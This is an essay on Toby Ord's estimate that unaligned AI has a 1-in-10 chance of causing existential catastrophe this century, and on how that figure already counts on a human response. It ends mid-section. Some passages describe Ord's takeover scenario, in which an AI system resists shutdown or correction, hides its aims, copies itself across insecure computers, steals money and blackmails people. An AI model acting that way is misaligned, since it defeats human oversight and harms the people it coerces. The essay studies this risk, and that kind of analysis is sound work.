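# Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI and the human response it assumes

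## What Ord estimated in 2020

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* is a 2020 book by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had earlier worked on global poverty and helped to found the effective altruism movement. Ord argues that humanity's power over the world has grown much faster than its wisdom, making the few centuries around the present the most dangerous it has lived through. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Precipice* (2020), he explained the title by describing humanity inching along a narrow ledge above a drop, with an almost unlimited future ahead if it gets across. He also estimated each major risk over the next hundred years. The largest estimate, about 1 in 10, is for unaligned artificial intelligence, and it already allows for the efforts he expects people to make against the danger.

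### What counts as a catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but he also includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes. A disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts this definition and cites Ord's one-in-ten figure for AI.

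In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), a long interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said he dates the catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come well before anyone dies. With an asteroid, that would be the last day on which people could have launched a deflection mission or begun to stockpile enough food. Likewise, if people irreversibly lost control to an AI system in 2115 and the worst consequences arrived decades later, the event would still fall within the hundred years that Ord's estimate covers.

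### What Ord means by unaligned AI

Unaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from human values, and Ord mainly has in mind a system that takes control of the future away from people. His account in the book starts with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system is rewarded for some outcomes and learns to steer towards them. Ord argued that in 2020 nobody knew how to write human values into a reward function (the rule that determines what earns reward) or could reliably infer them from human behaviour, so any near-term attempt would leave out things people care about.

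The omission might do little harm in a weak system, but a very capable one could work out that it will collect less reward if its owners switch it off or change its reward function, and more if it controls more money, computers and people. That would give it a motive to resist correction, gather resources, and hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. Ord calls these instrumental goals, meaning that the system pursues them because they help with almost any final goal, not necessarily because it feels fear or ambition.

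Ord argues that an AI system could take control without a body, since Hitler and Stalin won power by using words, rather than their own physical strength, to get other people to do the physical work. In one route he sketches, the system copies itself onto thousands of insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money through them, and then pays or blackmails people to act for it. Human criminals have already managed each of these steps, and together they would give the system roughly the reach of a large criminal underworld. Ord admits that getting from there to control of the world is more speculative, and he offers the route as an illustration of what is possible, not a prediction.

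Ord's 1 in 10 includes futures in which people survive, so his chance of extinction through AI must be lower. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI as an extinction risk, because it is unclear that even an AI that had gone badly wrong would want to kill everyone. Humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. But people who survived only because such a system allowed it would have lost the power to shape their own future, which meets his definition of existential catastrophe.

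It is less clear what else the 1 in 10 covers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Michael Aird noted that "unaligned AI" might include not only systems that disregard their operators' wishes, but also systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to help, faithfully serve a malicious owner, serve what humanity wrongly believes it values, or have no aims of their own but destabilise something like nuclear strategy. Aird could not tell whether Ord's estimate covers all five kinds or only some. If it covers only some, the risk from the others might be negligible, or it might be substantial but left out, in which case the total risk from AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

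Ord's words support a narrower reading but don't settle the matter. He wrote in the book that he had concentrated on an AI system seizing control because he found it the most plausible existential risk from AI, and he mentioned misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as "other threats". In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he again said he had focused on the takeover scenario, which he credited to the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom.

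### The figures and their margin of error

Ord collected his estimates in a single table. These are its larger entries, with nuclear war and climate change for comparison:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
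| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimate for AI is higher than those for all the other risks combined, which add up to about 9%. His total of 1 in 6 is a little lower than the sum of the entries, about 19%, as it should be, because humanity can lose its potential only once. Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk, as if they were independent, leaves about an 18% chance of catastrophe, which is close enough to 1 in 6 for numbers this rough.

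Ord's estimates are rough. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to separate these subjective estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, such as astronomers' calculations of asteroid impacts. He did not expect his discussion of a risk to compel readers to accept his number for it. He gave numbers anyway because words like "serious" can describe either a one-in-a-million risk (his example is the kind for which people wear a seatbelt) or a far larger one, and he thought it would be almost irresponsible to leave readers guessing which he meant.

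Ord warned in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI gives a range from about 3% to about 30%. Aird found this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and suspected that even after years of research a person might reasonably remain unsure about the order of magnitude. One commenter under Aird's post proposed that Ord had simply rounded to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two powers of ten is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from each, so "within a factor of 3" would mean the same thing as "the right order of magnitude". This explanation fits the AI estimate, but it fits the estimates of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 less well because they are not powers of ten.

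Ord was less strict about his estimate in conversation than in his caption. He said that putting the risk from AI at 2% would not be very different from his own 10%, even though the two differ by a factor of 5. He was thinking of how much evidence it would take to move a person from one view to the other. A chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a chance of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Moving from the first to the second takes evidence about five and a half times as likely to turn up in a world where AI goes well as in one where it ends in catastrophe. On a question with so little data, one good argument or a change in how AI systems work could provide that. Ord added that the right course of action would be much the same at either figure.

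### Half of a fifth

Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues how the 10% breaks down. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%. If they do, he gave humanity an 80% chance of surviving the transition in charge of its own future, which leaves a 20% chance that it does not:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The first step concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in Ord's reasoning means AI that outperforms humans in almost every task. The 20% is the conditional risk, the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI is built. Quoting Ord's 10% as the danger of AGI once built understates his estimate by half, because the 10% also includes futures in which AGI never arrives. The calculation has no term for a catastrophe caused by less capable AI systems, which is some further reason to read the estimate as mostly about takeover.

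Ord based his 50% estimate for smarter-than-human AI this century on other people's opinions as well as his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science). He said that the typical AI expert gives it about a 50% chance, and that surveys of the public produce about the same figure. He thought anyone with a wildly different number should explain why. In the book, he describes a 2016 survey of more than 300 leading machine-learning researchers. They put the chance of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 50% by 2061, on average, and at 10% by 2025.

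Ord warned against treating those dates as a forecast, since the researchers disagreed widely and their answers mostly show what experts found plausible. Still, a group that expects even odds by 2061 should expect better than even odds by 2120, so his first step is somewhat cautious compared with that one survey.

The 20% has weaker support, and Ord argued for it differently. He said that researchers trying to align AI with human values were finding the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, so he could not see how an outsider could justify much more than an 80% chance of success. He was now relying on the views of these researchers rather than those of the AI profession as a whole. In the same 2016 survey, half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to AGI having an extremely bad long-term impact, on the scale of human extinction. This shows, as Ord said, that the worry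 was not a fringe position, but 5% is a quarter of his own conditional figure.

Whether Ord was right to go higher depends largely on how much extra weight the specialists deserve. They had worked on the problem, and most of the surveyed researchers presumably had not. But people who already think alignment is hard are probably more likely to specialize in it, so their pessimism is not wholly independent evidence.

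Wiblin, who runs the 80,000 Hours podcast, defended Ord by arguing that anyone 95% sure that AGI will go well is very confident about the safety of a machine that does not exist yet and whose workings nobody can describe. Ord agreed that this would be a strong claim, though he did not call it unreasonable. He thought people should start with a realistic guess and adjust it as evidence comes in, rather than assume the probability is near zero until somebody proves the danger. For humanity losing control to something smarter, he said, that guess might lie anywhere between 5% and 95%.

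Ord said that his own figure is an average over a broad range of possibilities and that new evidence could change it substantially. He would be much less worried if AGI turned out to be a system that only answers questions, and nobody could or would turn it into an agent that pursues goals in the world.

Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, raised what may be the most awkward objection to the 20%. Unlike an asteroid, AGI would exist only if people built it, and hardly anyone wants the outcome Ord describes, so surely they would stop. Ord partly agreed, saying that if the danger were completely clear, one would hope that nobody would finish the machine or switch it on. But he doubted that it would ever be so clear. States built nuclear arsenals knowing what they could do, and some strategists counted the threat of mutual destruction as an advantage.

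With AI, Ord expected the arguments to stay uncertain, so a sensible person might put the danger at 20% while others put it at 50% or 2%. Those who put it at 2% would be the most likely to go ahead under economic or military pressure, and only a few of them would need to do so.

The exchange shows that much of the second step concerns human behaviour. It depends not only on how difficult alignment is, but also on how many people work on the problem before AGI arrives and whether companies and governments can hold back from building a system they have reason to fear. To reach 80%, Ord had to guess at all of these, and he assumed that people would do much more than they were doing in 2020.

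## Ord's reasons for counting the response in advance

In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that people often estimate future risks on the basis of "business as usual", which assumes that concern about the risks and the resources devoted to them stay at today's levels. His own numbers would have been "substantially higher" on that basis, but he thought they would also have been misleading. He thinks people will probably make substantial efforts to reduce the dangers as they grow, and an estimate that ignores such efforts would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. He therefore included those efforts in his best guess of what will happen. He adds that humanity might still do better than he expects, which would bring the risk below the figures in his table.

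Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is an all-things-considered estimate, so it already allows for the human response. This fits his definition, in the book, of the probability of an existential catastrophe as the degree of belief that humanity should have in it, given its best evidence. That evidence includes how people tend to act when they notice a danger. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient with pneumonia that she will almost certainly live is assuming that she will take her antibiotics. He would badly misinform her if he gave the death rate without treatment as her chance of dying.

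### Two bullets in the gun

Ord compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for the game with two bullets in the gun, but he expects it to remove one before pulling the trigger, and it might just have time to remove the other. In a six-chamber revolver, two bullets mean a 1 in 3 chance of death and one means 1 in 6, which is Ord's estimate of the total risk over the next hundred years.

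Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his best guess was about 1 in 3 if people mostly kept ignoring the risks. He wondered whether that should be the headline figure, since it is roughly the amount of risk that people could remove by acting. In April 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that humanity could raise its chance of getting through the century to 99% if it made the right choices, so he evidently thought that nearly all the risk could be removed.

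The passage and the image both concern all the risks together. Ord doesn't say how much higher his estimate for AI would have been under business as usual, or how the improvement divides between AI and the other risks. He was certainly counting on some response to AI. When Koehler asked him what efforts he was imagining, he talked about unaligned AI and engineered pandemics, the two risks he considers largest, but gave no separate figure for either.

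Ord was already assuming a human response before he published the book. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), the philosopher William MacAskill asked him for the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord put it at about 1 in 6, with something like 10% from AI. He thought there was a good chance, "particularly later in the century", that people would start handling the risks well. If he knew that they wouldn't, his answer would be more like 1 in 2 or 1 in 3, though he had not really tried to estimate it. By 2020 he had settled on 1 in 3 for that case, and his best guess with the response included was still about 1 in 6.

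### What "usual" means

Business as usual is hard to define. MacAskill took it to mean that nobody really cared or did anything, and Ord corrected him, describing a world much like that of 2018, "with us just running forward". When Koehler checked the same point two years later, Ord agreed that he meant continuing with roughly the present effort, not abandoning it. He added that the phrase could mean that effort stays at the same level or that it continues on the same trajectory, and that it is often unclear which a business-as-usual estimate assumes.

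"Business as usual" could mean very different amounts of safety work. Ord said in 2020 that dozens of people were working on AI alignment. Suppose there were 50. If business as usual means a constant level, there would still be 50 in 2050. If the field had been growing by 10% a year and "usual" means that the growth continues, there would be nearly 900. If it means that a constant share of AI researchers work on safety, the number would depend on how fast the whole industry grew. Anyone who gave a business-as-usual figure for AI risk would have to choose among these readings, and two people could give different figures merely because they had chosen differently.

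Ord avoids the choice by giving the overall chance that the catastrophe happens, which he said is what a probability normally means. He admitted a difficulty with this, which is that his estimate depends partly on whether people follow his advice. Koehler remarked that the book itself seemed to be an attempt to encourage the response, and if it persuaded many more people than Ord expected, his estimate would turn out too high.

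### Why Ord expected people to act

Ord's main reason was that the dangers would become harder to ignore. He thought that AI and engineered pandemics could each cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, but not in the next year. As the technologies mature, he told Wiblin and colleagues, people will see unmistakable signs of their power, and probably some near misses that show what an uncontrolled version can do. He hoped that those already worried about the risks would alert the rest of the world sooner. He did not think it would be hard to persuade people that losing everything humanity values would be terrible, as long as advocates stopped presenting the argument as mathematics about tiny probabilities and enormous numbers of future lives.

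He could also point to cases in which people had responded. Astronomers confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and there was no good evidence until 1980 that one had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers then took the problem to the US Congress, won support from both parties for a search, and by 2020 had found about 95% of the asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across. The example is encouraging, but nobody was making money from asteroids and, as Wiblin noted, the work was cheap enough for one country to take on.

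The growth of environmentalism is probably a closer comparison. Ord recalled that in the 1950s hardly anyone thought of the environment as a moral question, yet within ten years of the movement starting, all but one of the English-speaking countries had a minister for it. He expected concern for humanity's long-term survival to spread in a similar way. These examples made Koehler more worried, because climate change and factory farming had both got worse while more people came to care about them. Ord replied that the harm had often fallen relative to the size of the economy, and that Britain had nearly stopped burning coal. But he accepted that his examples only get "halfway to the argument". They show that a moral idea can become common sense within a generation, but people may still not act on it.

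Near misses, too, have a mixed record of leading to better precautions, including in Ord's own examples. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct line between their governments because slow messages had nearly led to disaster. But in 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a leaking pipe at a British high-security laboratory and caused an outbreak among livestock. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence, and two weeks later the virus leaked again.

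People who wait for a near miss or an unmistakable warning from a dangerous AI system may never get one. The kind of system Ord fears would hide its plans until it was too late to resist, and he also thinks progress may come very suddenly. Weaker systems could misbehave openly before then, and Ord's expectation seems to depend on that kind of warning, but he did not explain why people should expect those failures to be alarming enough and early enough.

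Ord also doubted that governments would invest enough in reducing global risks. He gave some weight to MacAskill's argument that people would surely make the effort if disaster were close, since almost nobody wants everyone to die and governments more or less function. But Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so a British government that cares only about its own citizens counts about 1% of the benefit of reducing a global risk, and may underinvest by a factor of 100. If it also ignores future generations, it will undervalue the work by far more.

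Ord thought governments might do enough to prevent a catastrophe even if they grossly undervalued the stakes, because the stakes are so high. He was less hopeful about AI. Countries had spent decades arguing over who should cut carbon emissions first, even though the science was fairly clear, and the arguments about AI were much more abstract. He was "just not sure" that the world's political processes would manage such a problem well. This is quite a pessimistic view of the institutions that would have to provide much of the substantial response his estimate assumes.

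### The response he had in mind for AI

Ord never lists the measures that his 1 in 10 estimate assumes, so they have to be inferred from what he describes and recommends elsewhere. The best source is the book's chapter on AI, where he writes that humanity's survival may depend on whether people learn to align and control AI systems faster than they learn to build dangerous ones. Researchers were already trying to make AI more secure, more robust and easier to interpret, but very few were working on the central problem of aligning it with human values. More and better alignment research is therefore the clearest part of the response he had in mind.

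He also saw concern growing among the people who build AI. He calls a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico a watershed, because many participants signed an open letter about the need for serious work on making AI robust and beneficial. In 2017, at Asilomar in California, AI researchers agreed on a set of principles, one of which was to plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, 48% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 12% a lower one. Ord had good evidence that concern in the field was rising from a low base, though researchers who want more safety research won't necessarily do it or fund it.

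The book ends with more than fifty policy and research recommendations, of which four concern unaligned AI:

- encourage international collaboration on safety and risk management
- explore options for governing advanced AI
- do technical research on aligning advanced AI with human values
- do technical research on other aspects of AGI safety, such as secure containment and tripwires

Some of Ord's general recommendations would also help with AI. He wants each major power to appoint a senior official to watch for existential risks that can realistically be foreseen in the next twenty years. He also wants people to explore new international institutions and the possibility of making it an international crime to deliberately or recklessly impose a risk of human extinction.

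Michael Aird reviewed Ord's list of recommendations in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, which he drafted in April 2020. He thought the four AI items were excellent but was slightly surprised by what they left out, such as research into what human values are, more theoretical work on how intelligent agents reason, and efforts to formalise and criticise the arguments for AI risk. He did not press the point, since Ord may have meant the broader items to cover some of this, and any short list will omit something that someone wants included.

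Ord's AI recommendations most lack a sense of scale. For engineered pandemics, he proposes raising the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million, with a matching increase in staff and a new power to investigate suspected breaches. A reader could check ten years later whether governments had done that. The recommendation to "explore options for the governance of advanced AI" gives no budget or deadline, and holding a single workshop would arguably satisfy it.

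Ord had a reason for making vague recommendations. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it is very easy to create harmful policy, and that people who correctly diagnose a big problem often spend much less time on the solution and promote the most obvious one. He wanted the book to last, so he kept to fairly safe suggestions. He still wanted people to act on them, and his estimate rests on what he thought people would do. He presumably expected some of his recommendations to succeed and others to go nowhere, but he didn't say which.

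### Why the response did not include slowing down

Ord did not propose that anyone slow the development of AI. In April 2020 he agreed with an interviewer for the Future of Life Institute that slowing humanity's growing power would not work and that people should concentrate on wisdom instead. He called it "extremely difficult in practice" for humanity to go slow on technology, and said, "I don't recommend that we try." He thought the problem would not be very hard if humanity acted as one player, since it could take more care and invest heavily in good institutions. But if one country holds back, others may run ahead and create much the same risk.

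Ord had two reasons for not calling for a slowdown, and both were about technology in general. The first was that a slowdown probably could not work without coordination between countries. The second was that few people already cared about humanity's long-term future, and arguing against technological progress would waste their energy and annoy the people they needed to persuade. Both reasons depended on the situation in 2020, and the second would be much weaker once the public began to worry about AI on its own. Ord later supported a moratorium.

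In 2020, Ord wanted the developers of a new technology to treat its safety as part of the cost of doing business, and countries to find ways to make sacrifices together that none would make alone. He also wanted more scientists to go into government and more people in science to consider policy. In the book, he reports that people who urge caution about AI typically ask for alignment research, not regulation. If survival depends on alignment research staying ahead of AI capability, Ord expected nearly all the help to come from speeding up alignment. In his 1 in 10 estimate, he probably gave little weight to governments deliberately holding AI back, though he never ruled it out.

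### Why obvious danger might not stop the builders

Koehler had suggested, though, that developers might stop voluntarily if the danger became obvious. Ord regarded this as an interesting argument for scepticism about AI risk, because it gets stronger as more researchers accept that the risk is real. He grants in the book that the argument would work if everyone were wise, altruistic and coordinated. In practice, he writes, people tend to develop a technology as soon as they can and deal with the consequences later.

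One problem is the disagreement he had described to Koehler, which leaves the decision to whoever is least worried. Ord links this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which a group ends up taking a harmful action because any one of its members can take it alone. Suppose that ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

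1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So if each company would make the right decision nine times out of ten, at least one of them would still build the system about two times out of three. Real companies read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their mistakes would overlap and the true figure would be lower. But a company that thinks a rival is about to build the system has less reason to hold back. In the book, Ord adds that a few people might welcome a world run by machines, and they could build the system deliberately.

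Another problem is that builders may take a risk they fully understand. Ord's example is a researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of disaster but expects to get most of the benefits if things go well. Going ahead could be rational for that person but terrible for everyone else, who would share the danger without having much say. A government can stop this within its own country, but nobody has that authority over states, and a state that goes slowly may fear that another will take the benefits first. A treaty would help only if its members could check that the others were keeping to it, which Ord thinks would be even harder with AI than with biological weapons.

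Ord expected warnings to bring in more researchers, money and political attention, but he did not expect them to persuade every capable company and government not to build AGI. That is compatible with giving humanity an 80% chance of coming through if AGI arrives. But unless institutions can restrain the least cautious developer first, alignment research has to work well enough to protect people even from that developer.

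### What the estimate gains and what it leaves open

Ord's choice to count the human response in advance seems right for a forecast. People who ask about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe usually want to know what will happen, and that depends partly on what humans do. The choice also makes his figure easier to compare with other people's. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 were presumably also saying what they expected, not what would happen if everyone's efforts stayed at that year's level.

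Climate change is a good example of how assuming business as usual can mislead. In his 2024 talk, Ord pointed out that people had lowered the risk by bringing emissions below the level they would have reached under business as usual. He separated this from the news that temperatures are probably less sensitive to emissions than scientists had feared, which meant the risk had always been lower than people thought.

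The same distinction applies to Ord's 1 in 10. Discovering that alignment is easier than it looked would be a reason to lower the estimate. A new safety institute or a large research budget would be a reason only if it went beyond what Ord expected, because his estimate already includes the response he expected. A business-as-usual estimate assumes no increase in effort, so any real increase would be a reason to lower it.

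Ord did not say how large a response he expected or who would make it. "Substantial efforts" could mean a few hundred alignment researchers or a hundred thousand, with or without binding international rules. His interviews suggest that he counted heavily on researchers and a change in public morality, and expected governments to follow late and spend too little, but that is an inference from scattered remarks.

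Timing matters more for AI than for most of the other risks. Ord's remark at EA Global that people might get their act together "particularly later in the century" makes sense for a danger that recurs every year, such as nuclear war, because a late improvement still protects all the years after it. But AGI would arrive only once, and if it arrived in 2045, a serious response that began in 2060 would be too late. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of AGI by 2061, and Ord wrote that preparing for such a change might take more than a couple of decades. His estimate therefore depends on much of the response to AI coming well before the end of the century, and he gave no date for it.

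## What the assumption does to the number

Ord's 10% is a 50% chance of AGI multiplied by a 20% conditional risk, and the human response is hidden inside the 20%. To bring it out, one can list the levels of response that people might manage, give each a probability, and ask how dangerous AGI would be at each level. The chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI is then:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × Σ [P(response) × P(catastrophe | AGI, response)]

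The Σ means adding up the bracketed term for every level of response, and the vertical bar means "given". The 20% is an average of the risks at the different levels, weighted by how likely each level is. Ord gave this average but never listed the levels. The business-as-usual and scenario figures that follow are calculated from his numbers, or from invented ones where he gave none, and are not his own estimates.

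The formula keeps the chance of AGI outside the sum, which treats the response as able to make AGI safer but not to prevent it from being built. This roughly matches Ord's view in 2020, when he expected little deliberate slowing down. But a response could also make AGI less likely. If a moratorium cut the chance of AGI this century from 50% to 40%, the 10% risk would fall to 8% even if AGI were just as dangerous.

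### Taking the two bullets literally

Ord didn't say how much of the fall in total risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6 comes from lower AI risk, but the two totals limit how much of it could.

Suppose that the risks are independent. With the response included, humanity has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving all of them and a 9 in 10 chance of surviving AI. Its chance of surviving everything except AI is therefore:

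(5/6) ÷ (9/10) ≈ 0.926

That puts the other risks together at about 7.4%. Under business as usual, the chance of surviving everything drops to 2 in 3. If the response lowers only the risk from AI, the other risks are 7.4% in both cases and AI has to account for the whole difference:

1 − (2/3) ÷ 0.926 ≈ 0.28

The same method gives a business-as-usual figure for AI under other assumptions about where the response reduces risk. The conditional risks in the table are all based on a 50% chance of AGI.

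| What the response lowers | AI risk under business as usual | Conditional risk under business as usual | All other risks under business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other risks | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| Every risk, by roughly half | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| Only the risk from AI | 28% | 56% | 7% |

Exact halving gives a business-as-usual total of 32%, slightly under 1 in 3. The AI figure would have to be 21% for the total to be exactly 1 in 3.

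It is hard to believe that Ord had 10% in mind as his business-as-usual figure for AI, because the other risks would then have to fall from 26% to 7% while decades of alignment research did nothing to reduce the risk from AI. But he expected a response to engineered pandemics as well, so 28% doesn't fit well either. About 20% is the most natural guess. It also fits another remark he made to Wiblin and colleagues, that cutting a risk by a given proportion is probably about equally hard whether the risk is large or small. Equal effort would then halve a large risk as readily as a small one, though people might not put equal effort into each.

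The revolver image may be too coarse to support this much precision. Six chambers can only show multiples of one sixth, so any business-as-usual total between 25% and 42% would round to two bullets. A total of 25% would change the 28% in the last row to 19%, and a total of 42% would change it to 37%. Ord also gave 1 in 3 without the image, but in 2018 he had allowed that the total might be 1 in 2. If it were, and the response lowered only the risk from AI, the business-as-usual figure for AI would be 46% and the conditional risk would be 92%, which is higher than anything in Ord's case for AI risk supports.

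Ord's margin of error, a factor of 3, is also wider than the effect of the response, a factor of about 2. This is a weaker objection than it looks, because if he is wrong about how hard alignment is, his estimates with and without the response are probably wrong in the same direction. He could misjudge both badly and still be about right that one is twice the other.

It is harder to defend the assumption that the risks are independent. A war between great powers could make governments careless with both AI and dangerous pathogens, and if humanity ignores one of these risks, it will probably ignore the other. Risks that tend to arise in the same futures overlap, so each could be somewhat larger without pushing the total above 1 in 3.

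### Averaging over possible responses

Ord's estimate has to cover strong, moderate and weak human responses, not only business as usual. A strong response could mean thousands of alignment researchers and rules that bind even the least careful developer, while a weak one could mean not much more than the effort of 2020. The next example uses invented inputs that average out at his 20%.

| Response | Chance of this response | Conditional risk | Contribution to the average | Total AI risk if this response were certain |
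|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 10% | 3 points | 5% |
| Moderate | 50% | 18% | 9 points | 9% |
| Weak | 20% | 40% | 8 points | 20% |
| All together | 100% | 20% | 20 points | 10% |

Now suppose someone who holds this view learns for certain that the response will be moderate. That might mean a safety effort many times larger than the one in 2020, but the total only falls from 10% to 9%, because the forecaster had already counted on something like it. The total falls at all because a weak response, which had only a 1 in 5 chance but supplied 8 of the 20 points, is now ruled out.

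This is an instance of a general law of probability, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Your current estimate must equal the average of the estimates you might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one. In the example, 0.3 × 5% + 0.5 × 9% + 0.2 × 20% = 10%. The law holds because in every future that contains a catastrophe, the evidence either turned up beforehand or it didn't, so the average counts each such future once.

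The possible changes can differ in size. Here the news has an 80% chance of lowering the estimate, most likely by a single point, and a 20% chance of doubling it. A forecaster could therefore make small cuts to an estimate like Ord's for years even if the original estimate wasn't too high.

Yudkowsky illustrates how people violate conservation of expected evidence with the story of Spee, a confessor to women accused of witchcraft. Spee saw that accusers treated it as proof of guilt whether a woman fled or stayed. A person who lowers their estimate of AI risk whenever a government founds a safety institute, but wouldn't have raised it if no government had done so, is making a milder version of the same mistake.

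Such an institute is also only partial evidence about the overall response. Suppose that governments have a 90% chance of founding safety institutes if the response is going to be strong, 70% if it is going to be moderate and 40% if it is going to be weak. Given the chances in the table, the institutes have a 70% chance of appearing:

- If they appear, the chance of a weak response falls from 20% to about 11%, and the total risk from 10% to 8.7%.
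- If they don't, the chance of a weak response rises to 40%, and the total risk to 13%.

The forecaster mostly expected the institutes, so founding them changes the estimate less than failing to found them would.

A response already counted in an estimate therefore lowers it only if it is better than what the forecaster expected on average across all the possible responses, including the bad ones. That is why even the most likely response in the table lowered the total by a point. If a forecaster had counted on a hundredfold increase in alignment research and the field grew only tenfold, the estimate should go up despite the growth.

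The Covid pandemic brought both bad and good surprises. Many biosecurity specialists had expected it to set off a burst of spending on defences against future pandemics, followed by a return to neglect. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that the burst never came, and that spending was disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States. Anyone whose risk estimate had assumed the burst should have raised that estimate, even if these governments spent a little more than before. The good surprise was vaccines. The expert consensus was that one would take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one.

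The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied similar reasoning to people who became much more worried about AI after trying a new model such as GPT-4. He writes that their change of mind can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, or if they came across other unexpected evidence, such as experts signing letters and quitting their jobs.

Letters of that kind could raise or lower Ord's estimate. They show that concern is rising, which makes a strong response more likely. But they also show that people who know the technology well are frightened of it, which is a reason to raise the estimated risk for any given level of response. The overall effect depends on which was the bigger surprise, and a forecaster who had expected the letters needn't change the estimate.

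### Three misreadings

Ord's 10% already assumes a human response, but people can easily take it to be the danger if nobody acts, which makes the situation look better than Ord thinks it is. A reader might conclude that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if it ignores the problem, or might subtract from the 10% for every new safety measure. If the response halves the risk, the figure for business as usual is nearer 20%. The figure for no action at all would be higher still, because business as usual includes the effort already under way in 2020. If governments took the 10% as a reason to relax, a weak response would become more likely and the true risk would be greater than 10%.

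Another mistake is to discount the figure again for progress that it already includes. Someone might reason that researchers will surely learn a lot about alignment before AGI arrives, so the real risk must be about half Ord's figure. In the invented example, half is 5%, which is right only if a strong response is certain, and this person has no new evidence for raising its chance from 30%.

A reader who thinks Ord was too pessimistic about people can change the probabilities of the different responses. If a weak response is impossible and strong and moderate responses are equally likely, the conditional risk is 14% and the total risk is 7%. But the reader then needs a reason to rule out a weak response. Expecting people to react when they see the danger isn't enough, because Ord assumed that they probably would.

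Raising the 10% merely because AI companies are racing each other would also be double counting, since Ord had already allowed for competition and for builders who underrate the danger. In his 2024 talk, he said that people had long known racing was possible, but he presented the race between the largest companies on Earth, which began in 2023, as new. A new development like that can be a reason to revise the estimate.

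Lastly, the 10% doesn't measure how much good one more researcher or one more million dollars would do, which depends on how quickly the risk falls as effort increases. In the invented example, moving from a weak response to a moderate one removes 11 percentage points of risk, and moving from moderate to strong removes only 4. Ord's estimate would be the same 10% whether extra effort achieved nothing or a little more removed most of the danger. Michael Aird notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that the estimates mainly concern the scale of each problem, rather than how tractable or neglected it is or how many jobs and donation opportunities it offers, so their lessons for anyone choosing a career aren't obvious.

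Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a simple model in which the size of a risk makes no difference to the value of removing it. Suppose that humanity faces the same existential risk, r, in every century, and that people can only do something about the risk in their own. Humanity will then last 1/r centuries on average, which is 2 centuries if the risk is 50% and 100 centuries if it is 1%. People who eliminate the risk in their own century save a future of that length from a danger that had probability r:

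r × (1/r) = 1 century

When the risk is larger, people trying to reduce it have more to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel. Ord thought this account was incomplete, because if risk is high now and will fall later, a larger risk today does make reducing it more valuable. But that conclusion depends on what happens in later centuries, which the estimate for this century doesn't cover.

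Koehler suggested that a high risk might be easier to halve, because it could mean that people were doing something stupid that they could easily stop. Ord's guess was that halving a risk takes about the same effort at most levels, except when disaster is almost certain and has many causes. If he is right, the work that would cut a 20% risk to 10% would cut a 10% risk to 5%, saving half as many percentage points. So if other people respond well, one person's extra effort is worth somewhat less than a business-as-usual estimate would suggest.

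People who were always going to help, such as a student who has long planned to become an alignment researcher, are arguably part of the response that Ord assumed. The student therefore can't subtract the effect of her future work from his 10%. Her contribution is the difference between 10% and the very slightly higher figure that would be right if she did something else.

### Less time before an early AGI

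Ord's estimate averages over early and late arrivals of AGI and over strong and weak responses. The earlier AGI arrives, the less time people have to build a response.

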